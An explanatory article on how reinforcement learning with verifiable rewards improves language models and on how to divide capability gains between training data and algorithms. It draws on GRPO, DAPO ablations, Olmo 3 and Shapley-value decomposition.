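# Attributing capability gains between training data and reinforcement learning algorithms

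## How reinforcement learning improves language models, and the dispute over the cause

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Many then add mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected material such as mathematics, code and worked solutions. The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

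For several years the score usually came from a second neural network that had learned to predict which answers people would prefer. From late 2024 developers put far more weight on a simpler source of reward, a program that checks whether the answer is right. In *Tulu 3*, Lambert, Morrison, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert traces the method back through research from 2022 and 2023, and credits OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to use it successfully. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) reported that one RL run, with no human-written solutions to imitate, raised an experimental model, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

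People disagree about whether to credit gains like that one to the data the model trained on or to the method that made the training possible. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what happens in a single training step.

### One step on one problem

Lambert's chapter uses the example of finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, which is 77. The verifier, the program that decides whether an attempt earns a reward, needs only that number and a rule for finding the final answer in the model's text.

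The model first generates a group of rollouts, which are complete attempts at the problem. Generation is partly random, so the attempts differ. Suppose that out of eight rollouts, two reach 77, three count 1 as a prime and reach 78, two leave out the 2 and reach 75, and one stops before adding 19 and reaches 58. The verifier gives the first two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0. It checks only the final number, so a rollout that reached 77 through two cancelling errors would also get a 1.

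The next step is to compute each rollout's advantage, a number that determines how strongly training will raise or lower that rollout's probability. The best-known method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. An earlier algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), measures rewards against the prediction of a second network, typically about as large as the model itself. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, which saves a good deal of memory and computation.

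The update then weights every token by its rollout's advantage and adjusts the network's parameters so that tokens from the two correct attempts become more probable and tokens from the six wrong ones less probable. A clipping rule keeps each change small. *DAPO* (Yu et al., 2025) points out that, with the usual setting of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to at most 0.012 in one update. Some versions also penalise the model for drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

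Training has made the model slightly more likely to do what it already did in two of its eight attempts, without showing it how to add up primes. The next time it sees the problem, perhaps three attempts will succeed. Lambert notes that RLVR can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on example answers makes one or two passes.

### Problems that teach nothing

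If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, so the mean and every difference from it are also 0. The standard deviation is 0 as well, so the formula would divide zero by zero, and in practice programmers set the advantages to zero. The same happens if all eight attempts succeed, because every reward then equals the mean of 1. In both cases the developer has run eight rollouts on a problem that contributes nothing to the update.

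The table gives the advantages for a group of eight. The last column is the sum of their absolute values, which roughly measures how much the problem contributes.

| Correct rollouts | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 6.9 |
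| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

In GRPO, a problem contributes most to training when the model solves it half the time. A correct rollout gets the most weight when it is the only one in its group, which is useful if the model has found a new line of reasoning and harmful if it guessed. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) addresses the case of guessing. The weight on a correct rollout is the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts, regardless of how the model reached its answer.

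If the model solves a problem with probability p and generates G rollouts, the chance that they are all right or all wrong is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts, 10% of groups give no training signal on a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time, and 92% give none on a problem it solves 1% of the time. Raising the group to 64 rollouts, the number Shao and colleagues used, lowers that 92% to about 53% but takes eight times as much sampling, and no number of rollouts helps when p = 0.

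Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, attempt each of 37,970 mathematics problems eight times before any training. It got all eight attempts right or all eight wrong on 51.4% of them. If a developer drew problems at random from that pool, about half the rollouts would provide no training signal, at least at the start. Yu and colleagues found that the share of problems with every attempt correct kept rising through training, so they generated extra groups and discarded the uniform ones until the batch was full. Lambert's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* describes another common remedy, which is to test the problems beforehand and keep those that the model solves roughly 20 to 80% of the time.

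*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes GRPO as a natural curriculum, because only problems at the edge of the model's ability change the model. That description is generous, since the developer still spends compute on the other problems. GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail, partly because it uses the group average as its baseline. Koyluoglu lists methods that use another baseline or extract some signal from these uniform groups, but none of them can reinforce a correct attempt that never occurs.

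So the value of a problem as training data depends on which model attempts it and how many times. The same question can be worthless for one base model and close to ideal for another.

### What goes into a run

A reinforcement learning run needs a base model, a set of problems, a verifier, an algorithm and computing power. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI started from its DeepSeek-V3-Base model and used mathematical, coding and logic problems. A rule-based verifier checked final answers or ran code against test cases, and the model earned a further reward for keeping to the required format. The algorithm, GRPO, used 16 rollouts (attempted solutions) for each of 32 problems per step, or about 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 steps. Yu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, on 17,000 mathematics problems with a modified GRPO, also using 16 rollouts per problem but 512 problems per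 batch. Generating rollouts tends to take more computing power than learning from them. For Olmo 3, whose developers published its whole training process, Lambert estimates that generation used 5 to 14 times as much computing as training.

Outside mathematics, the problem and the verifier usually come together in an RL environment, which consists of a task, a setting where the model can act (such as a copy of a website or a file system), and a check on the outcome.

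These inputs partly depend on one another. Answers to competition problems come in many forms, and a simple program may fail to recognise a correct one. Yu and colleagues therefore changed the data to suit the verifier, using a language model to rewrite questions so that the answer was a whole number. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. Selecting problems by pass rate similarly ties the data to the base model. The text the model learns from, the rollouts, is also generated by the model itself during the run.

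The base model matters more than its place in the list suggests. The ingredients of RLVR existed for years before it produced strong results, and Lambert reports that several sources date its success on reasoning to models from about 2024 onwards. This may be because weaker models would have failed most problems worth training on at every attempt, leaving the algorithm with nothing to reinforce.

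### The two positions

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in computing power and a remainder they call "algorithmic progress". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines this remainder as a fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, through better algorithms or better data, and acknowledges that the name is a bit of a misnomer.

Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, thinks the name is seriously misleading. In August 2025 he argued that forecasters should track compute, algorithms and data separately, and that a large part of the progress they credit to algorithms comes from data. He says few purely algorithmic changes in recent years had a massive effect, while developers moved from barely filtered web pages to specialised, often synthetic material aimed at the skills that benchmarks test. His main example compares two open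 models. Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture as the older Llama 2 but performs far better, and he attributes the difference almost entirely to its training data.

Millidge acknowledged arguing from experience without detailed measurements. The example is also weaker than it looks, because Qwen3's developers trained it with RL too, using a recipe that Lambert describes as similar to R1's. Some of the difference between the two models may therefore come from RL.

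His position on RLVR is more mixed than the headline claim. He names the switch to RLVR, along with working out how to do mid-training, as the main algorithmic advance of the period. But he adds that both depend vitally on their datasets, and that the success of RL was in good part a data breakthrough, since base models had become good enough to earn some reward on their first attempts. As with the all-wrong group, RL has no reward to learn from if every attempt fails, so part of the credit for RLVR belongs to the text used in pretraining.

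In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) takes up Millidge's point and lists data improvements and RLVR separately. A commenter on the essay made the opposing argument that synthetic data should count as algorithmic progress because better algorithms produce it. The commenter's example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its games were training data, yet few people would credit its success to data collection. The commenter added that even when people write the training tasks by hand, "the data would be useless without first inventing RLVR". If so, it is difficult to say whether the data or RLVR contributed more to the progress they produced together.

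The word "useless" is too strong for mathematics problems. Shao and colleagues took the roughly 144,000 questions for their RL stage from a set they had already used for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions. The word fits RL environments better. A copy of a shopping website, with a program that checks whether the right item is in the basket, is of little use for imitation learning unless somebody also records demonstrations.

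The algorithm also depends on the data, a point the commenter's argument omits. RLVR does nothing without problems to attempt, or when all the problems are too hard. If the data deserved no separate credit because it is useless alone, the algorithm would deserve none either. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that the credit can be divided at all, and it doesn't support giving the algorithm the larger share.

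Much of the apparent conflict arises because Millidge and the commenter are measuring different things. Millidge considers several years of progress as a whole, much of which came from pretraining, where one can at least imagine changing the dataset without changing the method. The commenter's strongest point concerns the part that came from RLVR, so they could both be right. They do disagree about how to classify synthetic data, but this is a choice of definition that no experiment will settle. Millidge counts it as data because models train on it, while the commenter counts it as algorithmic because of how it is produced.

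### Why the answer matters

Forecasts of AI progress depend partly on whether recent gains came from training data or from better algorithms. If they came mostly from paying experts to write problems and build environments, further gains depend on continued spending, and each new skill may need its own material. Millidge took the amount of this labour as a reason to expect general human-level AI somewhat later. That doesn't necessarily follow, because AI systems could take over much of the work of building environments. The cause also matters for forecasts of what happens once AI automates AI research, since better algorithms found by AI would speed up progress less if it were limited by data from the outside world.

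The source of past gains also matters for policy. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* examines algorithmic improvements that help more as compute grows. It treats their influence as moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress would fail without limits on compute. Its evidence concerns pretraining, so it applies to RLVR only by analogy.

A second use is judging how quickly rivals can catch up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* separates progress at the frontier from reductions in the compute needed to match a capability level that another developer has reached. It forecasts that this compute will fall by a factor of about 20 over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The forecast includes every source of the reduction, but the source matters to rivals. They can easily copy a published algorithm,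 whereas they would have to buy or rebuild a private collection of environments, or approximate it by training on the leading model's outputs.

Funders and laboratories must decide whether to hire people to improve the RL algorithm or pay for more and better problems. The share of past gains due to each is a poor guide to this decision, even when someone can calculate it. A laboratory with a good algorithm and a pool of problems that its model always solves should buy harder problems, regardless of what produced the previous year's gains.

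## Listing what changed and deciding what counts as data

To divide a capability gain between data and algorithm, we first list everything that differs between two models, then label each difference as data or algorithm. In one of the best-documented RLVR experiments, changing only the labels can reduce the algorithm's share of the gain from 100% to 15%.

### One ablation, four answers

*DAPO* describes an experiment at ByteDance and Tsinghua University that started from Qwen2.5-32B, a base model that scored near 0% on AIME 2024. Plain GRPO raised the score to 30%, well short of the 47% that DeepSeek had reported after training the same base model. The paper then lists five changes, added cumulatively, with the score after each, averaged over 32 attempts at the exam.

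| Change | What it does | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | | 30 | |
| Overlong filtering | Ignores rollouts that hit the length limit | 36 | +6 |
| Clip-higher | Lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 | +2 |
| Soft overlong punishment | Lowers the reward gradually for very long rollouts | 41 | +3 |
| Token-level loss | Gives every token equal weight, so long rollouts count for more | 42 | +1 |
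| Dynamic sampling | Drops problems whose rollouts all succeed or all fail, and draws replacements | 50 | +8 |

Yu and colleagues present these changes as improvements to the algorithm, which would credit all 20 points to the algorithm. But dynamic sampling determines which problems the model learns from, and most people would call that data selection. Counting its 8 points as data leaves 12 of the 20 points, or 60%, for the algorithm. Overlong filtering also discards training material, though it removes rollouts rather than problems. If that counts as data selection too, the algorithm's share falls to 6 points, or 30%. Soft overlong punishment changes the reward, which some researchers regard as part of the data. If that change is also counted as data, the algorithm's share is 3 points, or 15%.

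Each of these labellings is defensible, and researchers disagree about how to label the largest item, dynamic sampling. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) lists it among DAPO's improvements on GRPO, alongside the clipping rule. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats the same filter as a way to measure how hard a problem is for a particular model, which it discusses as a question of data quality.

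*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes similar filters in its sections on the algorithm and the dataset. The algorithm's filter drops groups of rollouts that all received the same reward. The dataset's filter is called "offline difficulty filtering". The developers sampled eight rollouts per problem from the starting model and removed every problem it solved six or more times. They used this offline filter for the 7-billion-parameter model. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they reused the smaller model's filtered problems and relied on filtering during the run. A reader who went by section headings could therefore count much the same filtering as data for one model and as algorithm for the other. One useful difference is that the filter inside the run adjusts as the model improves.

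The DAPO table also has gaps, because an ablation covers only the components that someone chose to test. Yu and colleagues rewrote their problems to have whole-number answers and removed the penalty for drifting away from the reference model, but neither change has its own row. The first 30 points, from near zero to plain GRPO, came from the problems, the verifier and the algorithm together, and the table doesn't separate their effects.

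The measurements are also less reliable than the table suggests. verl's *Recipe*, a documentation page for the open-source library on which Yu and colleagues built their system, gives results from later runs. The full method reached 52%, the method without dynamic sampling reached 50%, and a run that also lacked the token-level loss reached 44%. The combined gain from the two changes was similar, at 8 points in the later runs and 9 in the original table, but dynamic sampling contributed only 2 of the 8 points, compared with 8 of the 9 originally. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a 2-point difference is less than one problem, and the 44% run used different chips and older software.

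According to the same page, most of the original experiments, including the best one, ran without overlong filtering because it overlapped with the soft punishment for long rollouts. The 6-point gain in the table therefore belongs to a component that the final model apparently didn't use. If the soft punishment replaced the filtering, some or all of those 6 points should be attributed to the change in the reward.

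### The filter inside GRPO

DAPO's filter is explicit, but plain GRPO also contains one, which nobody added on purpose. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found it by comparing GRPO with Reinforce, a much older and simpler algorithm.

Xiong and colleagues' version of Reinforce gives each correct rollout a reward of +1 and each wrong one −1, and the update uses these rewards directly. If every rollout for a problem is wrong, the update makes them all less likely without indicating what would have been better. GRPO first subtracts the mean reward of the problem's rollouts, so a problem with only wrong rollouts has no effect. The researchers suspected that this difference accounted for much of GRPO's advantage over Reinforce. They trained two models on a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems, with four rollouts per problem, and averaged the scores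 on three mathematics benchmarks.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| Reinforce, dropping all-right and all-wrong groups | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Dropping the groups whose answers were all right or all wrong was enough to bring Reinforce level with GRPO. In a finer ablation on the Llama model, most of the improvement in training reward came from removing the all-wrong groups. Removing only the all-right groups did little, as did dividing by the standard deviation after both kinds had been removed.

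Xiong and colleagues found that subtracting the mean in Reinforce, with no other change, did not improve the reward and moved the model further from its starting point. This result fits this explanation badly, because subtracting the mean already gives uniform groups a weight of zero and so should have helped as much as the filter. The benefit of the filter may therefore depend on how the algorithm weights the remaining groups. The finer ablation also used only one small model, so its evidence about the mechanism is only suggestive.

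Xiong and colleagues conclude that their results show the importance of "sample selection over algorithmic design". Their runs all drew on the same pool of problems and differed in the rule for using it, so the experiment doesn't show how much a developer would gain by buying better problems. Such a rule needs its own label, separate from the data. We call it a "data policy", meaning a rule for selecting, weighting or mixing the items of a given pool during training.

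Plain Reinforce already achieved 93% of GRPO's gain over the untrained Qwen model and 73% of the gain for Llama, so the argument over the filter concerns only the remaining 7% and 27%.

### Three ways data can depend on a method

Data policy covers the rules for using a pool of data. But some of the pool itself would be of little use, or would not exist, without the method. This dependence takes three forms, which have different consequences for credit.

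**Existing material** existed before the method and became much more valuable afterwards. The clearest example is competition problems with known answers, which Yu and colleagues collected from the web and official competition pages. Another is unit tests, the small programs that developers write to check their code. People had already used both for evaluation and some kinds of training, so we should ask how much RLVR added to their value.

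The same data can lower a model's scores under one training method and contribute to a gain under another. *Olmo 3* reports that training a partly finished model to imitate answers from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5. Training the same checkpoint to prefer each of those answers over a worse one from a much smaller model raised the score to 72.9. The worse answers were new data, so the training method was not the only change.

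**Commissioned material** exists because the method created a demand for it. Most RL environments belong in this category. Epoch AI describes a clone of the Bloomberg financial terminal where the model must look up figures such as five-year growth rates, and an Excel clone with tasks such as building a pivot table, each with a program that checks the result. Hardly anyone would have paid for these at scale before developers could train on them, so RLVR deserves some credit for their existence. But someone still had to design and build them, and two laboratories with the same algorithm can own very different collections. Counting environments is a poor way to compare those collections because, as Epoch AI notes, one computer-use environment may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment commonly holds just one.

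**Generated material** comes from the training run itself. DAPO, for example, trained on 8,192 fresh rollouts per step. Rollouts are data in the ordinary sense, because the model learns from them. But almost any change to the algorithm, the problems or the base model also changes the rollouts, so nobody can hold them fixed while varying the algorithm in a normal run. An attribution should treat them as a result of the other inputs, because giving them a separate share would count the same improvement twice.

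Some material falls between these descriptions. DAPO's integer-answer problems are existing problems that the developers adapted to the method. The Olmo 3 developers went further with part of their coding data. They had models rewrite existing problems, write solutions and write new test cases, and kept the examples whose solutions passed more than 80% of the tests.

### The disputed cases

**Synthetic data.** Millidge classifies synthetic data by its use, and the commenter on Byrnes's essay classifies it by its origin. Neither rule works when applied consistently. Millidge's rule would make rollouts data too, and RLVR models learn only from rollouts during RL, so every improvement to GRPO would count as a data improvement. The commenter's rule would make web text algorithmic once it had passed through an automatic quality filter, which would leave very little on the data side.

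A more practical test is whether someone could save the material to a file and give it to a different training method. A finished set of synthetic problems passes because two laboratories could train on the same file with different algorithms, which is the experiment an attribution needs. For that comparison, the file is data. Recording the generator as a separate, earlier cause addresses the commenter's valid point about where the file came from.

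The same test gives a different result for AlphaGo Zero. The run itself produced the games the program played against itself, so they count as generated material when explaining its strength, and the credit goes mainly to the algorithm and the computing power. If another team had saved those games and trained a new network to imitate them, they would have been data for that network. Whether something counts as data therefore depends on the comparison being made.

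AlphaGo Zero is also an unusually clear case. Li and colleagues argue that self-play moves curation to an "anchor", meaning whatever turns generated attempts into feedback. In Go the anchor is the rules, which come with the game and always identify the winner. Self-play for language models needs a substitute. Among the systems they survey, one checks answers against a known key, another runs the model's code through a Python interpreter, and a third rewards whichever answer the model gives most often. The answer key is data that somebody supplied. The majority vote needs no outside material, but Li and colleagues warn that such labels can become less accurate as the generated tasks get harder. The analogy with AlphaGo Zero is therefore weakest for RLVR on problems that people wrote.

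**Verifiers.** Li and colleagues call the reward channel "also a data object", since it determines which attempts count as successes. Others would call a verifier software. Neither label is satisfactory, because developers can address the same problem by changing the data or the verifier. Yu and colleagues rewrote the questions to make the answers easier to check. The Olmo 3 developers dealt with the same difficulty by using SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, to compare the model's answer with the reference. If the verifier has its own line in the list, a reader can see that both changes served to make the reward more reliable.

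**Distillation.** In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The saved outputs pass the file test, so they are data for the model that learns from them. But the model that produced them can itself have been trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning, which the label "data" leaves out. *Olmo 3* describes a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that was first trained to imitate about 2.3 million examples, many of them with reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B. After this imitation training, the model averaged 70.1 on a set of benchmarks. RLVR raised the average to 71.9, or to 74.1 when the developers trained the model on preference pairs before RLVR.

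Both of those teachers had learned to reason partly through RL, so some of the 70.1 is the effect of RL that other companies ran, passed on to Olmo through the teachers' text. Someone who looked only at Olmo's own training would miss this and attribute about 2 points to RLVR and nearly all of the gain to imitation data. Anyone labelling distilled data should name the teacher and say how its developer trained it.

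### Three published schemes

Several writers have proposed ways of sorting these components, for different purposes. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he revised heavily in February 2026, Byrnes uses five categories:

- Changes to the core learning algorithm, such as the architecture and the optimizer. Apart from the Transformer, the design behind current language models, he thinks these improved training efficiency by a factor of less than about 10 since 2018.
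- Inventions that made it practical for models to process very long texts, which he considers important but can't quantify.
- Optimizations for particular hardware and training setups, which take endless work but always have a ceiling.
- Better data, including expert-written material, synthetic data and distillation, and perhaps filtering and ordering.
- Changes that he doesn't think anyone can properly express as efficiency, including RLVR, training on human preferences, and tools.

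Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, built this scheme to examine claims that training efficiency grows exponentially. It works less well for sorting changes within an RL run. For example, DAPO's dynamic sampling could go under data because it is a filter, under optimizations because it avoids updates with little signal, or under RLVR because it is useful only there.

Li and colleagues are more useful here, because they ask what a developer must disclose before anyone can interpret a gain. "Optimizer visibility is not causal isolation", they write, meaning that two systems can both advertise GRPO and differ in almost everything else. They want developers to declare seven things:

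1. the problems, including how often the base model solves them
2. the person or model that wrote any worked solutions
3. the setting in which the model searches, such as a code repository
4. the anchor, if the model generates its own tasks or labels
5. the verifier
6. the scaffold, which is the software around the model that handles tools, memory and stopping
7. the amount of computing the model may use when it answers.

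A claim about difficulty needs more detail because it holds only for one model under one sampling procedure. For such a claim, they ask for the base model, number of rollouts, temperature (how random the sampling was), verifier, range of pass rates, and date of the estimate. For agents that act in an environment, they ask for further details, including the starting state, permitted actions, failed attempts, retries, and the condition that ends the task. Separate lists cover training compute, data reuse, and loss function settings.

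The fields make a good checklist even for someone who rejects the labels. Li and colleagues' survey covers data, which they define broadly enough to include the reward. A reader who adopts their definition will credit data with improvements that an engineer would attribute to a better grader. Li and colleagues also say that their survey doesn't establish causal rankings.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) take the data side of the argument to its limit in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*. They show that pretraining, mid-training, imitation of worked solutions and some forms of RL can all use one loss function, which trains the model to make given text more probable. The developer's remaining choices are which data to use, in what proportions and when.

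Let p be the probability that the model solves a given problem. Reinforce, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, changes the parameters in the direction that raises p. A newer method called MaxRL raises log p instead. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, and it equals the gradient for imitating the model's own correct attempts. MaxRL is therefore ordinary imitation of the model's own successes, and Reinforce is the same with each problem weighted by p.

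Suppose the model solves one problem half the time and another a tenth of the time. Reinforce gives the easier problem five times the weight, while MaxRL in its ideal form weights them equally. With a finite number of rollouts N, MaxRL's weight on a problem is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the model's success rate on that problem. With 16 rollouts, the weight is about 1.00 for the easier problem and 0.81 for the harder one. With one rollout, it is p, the same as in Reinforce. Switching between the algorithms, or using more rollouts with MaxRL, is therefore mathematically identical to changing the mix of problems.

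This equivalence shows that the boundary between data policy and algorithm is partly a matter of notation. It doesn't show that RL gains are really data gains, since one could equally say that every choice of data mix is a choice of algorithm. It also covers only what Song and colleagues call suitable objectives, and it leaves out the limits that PPO and GRPO place on each update. The boundary around the pool is firmer, because rewriting the loss can't create new competition problems.

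### A labelling procedure

The following steps keep the labels consistent and show a reader where they affect the result.

1. List every component that differs between the two models, using the fields from Li and colleagues and adding the algorithm's settings and the training compute. Include changes that the developers mention only in passing, and write "unknown" where they disclosed nothing.
2. Give the verifier and any other change to the reward their own label.
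3. Label as data whatever someone could save before the run and give to a different training method. Note whether it is existing or commissioned material, and name the teacher if a model wrote it.
4. Label as data policy any rule that selects or weights items from the pool, wherever it sits in the code.
5. Label rollouts and self-play games from the run as generated, and give them no share of their own.
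6. Label the remaining changes to the update as algorithm, and keep extra computing separate.
7. Recalculate the result with the doubtful items moved to another label, and report the range.

The table applies this to two comparisons: DAPO against its developers' plain GRPO run, and DAPO against DeepSeek's run on the same base model.

| Component | Label | Plain GRPO (30%) to DAPO (50%) | DeepSeek's run (47%) to DAPO (50%) |
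|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Base model | Same | Same |
| Problems and answers | Data: existing, rewritten | Same 17,000 problems | Different; DeepSeek's set is unpublished |
| Answer checking | Verifier | Same | Details unknown |
| Penalty for long rollouts | Verifier | Added | Unknown |
| Dropping uniform groups | Data policy | Added | Unknown |
| Ignoring cut-off rollouts | Data policy | Tried, then apparently dropped | Unknown |
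| Clipping and token-level loss | Algorithm | Changed | Unknown |
| Computing | Compute | More rollouts per update | Half as many training steps |
| Rollouts | Generated | Different, as a result of the above | Different, as a result of the above |

In the comparison with plain GRPO, data policy accounts for 8 of the 20 points, the algorithm for 3, and the penalty for long rollouts for at least 3. How to attribute the other 6 depends on what happened to overlong filtering. Dynamic sampling, the data policy behind the 8 points, also increased the number of rollouts behind each update, so part of that gain may come from extra compute. verl is set to generate attempts at 1,536 problems at a time to fill a batch of 512.

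None of the difference between the two runs is due to data, because both used the same problems. The problems were still necessary, since without them the model would have had nothing to practise on and would have stayed near 0%.

We can't use the comparison with DeepSeek's run to divide the gap between training data and algorithm. The gap is 3 points, about one AIME problem. The two runs also trained on different problems, and most of the other entries in the list of changes are unknown.

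## Choosing the comparison, and why shares may not exist

Two people can agree on every label and still disagree about the shares, because a share also depends on which models they compare. This matters most when two changes work mainly in combination, because several equally legitimate comparisons then give very different shares.

In an invented example, a laboratory's old method is to imitate worked solutions, and its new method is RLVR. Its old data are textbook problems with solutions and answers. Its new data are those problems plus RL environments with no recorded demonstrations. The laboratory trains the same base model on all four combinations of method and data, using the same amount of compute each time, and scores each resulting model out of 100 on the same test.

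| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 20 | 20 |
| New method | 24 | 50 |

Imitation can't use environments that come without demonstrations, so adding them without changing the method leaves the score at 20. Switching to RLVR on the old problems adds only 4 points, because the base model already solves most of them on every attempt. Making both changes adds 30 points, bringing the score to 50.

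### Order and removal

If the laboratory switches to RLVR first, the score rises from 20 to 24, and then to 50 when it buys the environments. The method adds 4 points and the data add 26. If the laboratory buys the environments first, the score stays at 20 and then rises to 50 when it switches to RLVR, so the data add nothing and the method adds 30. The data's share of the gain is 87% in one order and zero in the other, even though the starting model, the final model and all the scores are the same.

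An ablation table that adds changes one after another shows only one possible order. The five changes in the DAPO table could be added in 120 different orders. Dynamic sampling comes last in the table, so its 8 points are the gain from adding it after the other four changes. It might have raised the score by a different amount if it had been added earlier.

Researchers also often start from the finished model and remove one change at a time. In the example, going back to the old method lowers the score from 50 to 20, a loss of 30, and going back to the old data lowers it from 50 to 24, a loss of 26. The two losses sum to 56, although the whole gain was 30. The laboratory could truthfully say that it would have lost 100% of its gain without RLVR and 87% without the environments.

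The excess is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects:

50 − 24 − 20 + 20 = 26

The new data add 26 points under the new method and none under the old one. The interaction is the difference between those two effects, 26 points. Comparing the method's effects gives the same result, since the new method adds 30 points with the new data and 4 with the old.

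The gain of 30 therefore consists of 4 points from the method alone, 0 from the data alone, and 26 that require both. Adding the changes in sequence credits all 26 to whichever comes second. Removing them one at a time counts the 26 points twice. Testing each change alone against the original model leaves out the 26 points, so the two effects sum to only 4.

Interactions can also be negative, typically when two changes fix the same fault. Suppose a model scores 20, and either of two fixes, or both together, raises the score to 30. Removing either fix from the finished model leaves the score at 30, so a removal test would make both look useless, although removing both lowers the score by 10 points. DAPO's two overlapping treatments of very long rollouts may be a real case.

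### Dividing the interaction with Shapley values

The best-known rule for dividing a joint gain is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 to calculate what each player in a cooperative game could expect to receive. It averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. The method adds 4 points when it comes first and 30 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 17. The data add 0 points when they come first and 26 when they come second, so their value is 13. Of the total gain of 30 points, the method therefore gets 57% and the data 43%.

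For n factors, let v(S) be the score with the factors in the set S switched to their new versions and the rest left at their old ones. The Shapley value of factor i is then the following sum, over every set S that doesn't contain i:

Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The expression in the first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

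Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, recommend the rule to economists, who often need to explain an outcome that depends on several inputs in a non-linear way. They list four properties that together single it out:

- The contributions sum to the total.
- The order in which someone lists or removes the factors makes no difference. Two factors that add the same amount to every combination therefore receive equal shares.
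- A factor that never changes the outcome receives nothing.
- The rule is linear. If a final score is the sum of two test scores, each factor's contribution to the total is the sum of its contributions to the two tests.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* has an equivalent list of three axioms and the same conclusion, that no other rule satisfies them.

We can derive the figures in the example from these properties without averaging over orders. Of the total gain, 4 points need only the method and 26 need both changes. The data make no difference to the 4 points, so the method gets credit for all of them. For the other 26, the method and the data are interchangeable, because neither achieves anything without the other. Their shares must be equal and sum to 26, so each gets 13. By linearity, we can add the parts, which gives 17 points for the method and 13 for the data.

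Audoly and colleagues work through an algebraic case with the same structure. One variable has an effect alone and a further effect when combined with a second variable, which has no effect alone. The second variable still receives half of the joint term.

The rule's main weakness as a measure of causes is that its equal split of the 26 points comes from the symmetry property. Nothing in the four training runs supports that split over one of 20 and 6. Other rules also sound reasonable, such as dividing the joint part in proportion to what each factor achieves alone. That rule would give all 30 points to the method, because the method alone adds 4 points and the data alone adds 0.

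This is hardly an objection to using Shapley values for their original purpose, dividing a joint payoff. If two teams have to divide a bonus, they need a rule they can both accept, and symmetric treatment is a good reason to accept one. A claim that RLVR caused 57% of an improvement is different, because readers will take it as a finding about the world. Epoch AI, for instance, used Shapley values to divide progress in image classification among computing power, algorithms and data. Such figures are informative only alongside the list of factors and the starting point used to calculate them.

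A full calculation needs a score for every combination of factors, so the number of training runs doubles with each added factor. DAPO's five changes would require 32 runs, but its table reports six scores.

### The list of factors

Shapley values also depend on how finely one divides the factors. Suppose a 30-point gain requires new problems (the data), a new loss function and a new verifier, and any two without the third produce no gain. The three are interchangeable, so each receives 10 points and the data's share is a third. Merging the loss function and verifier into a single factor called "algorithm" leaves two indispensable factors. Each then receives 15 points, so the data's share rises to a half even though the experimental results are the same.

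If a gain needs n components and d of them count as data, adding up the separate shares gives data d/n of the credit. Someone can therefore raise data's share by listing the problems and their reference answers as separate components, or lower it by listing the clipping rule separately from the advantage formula.

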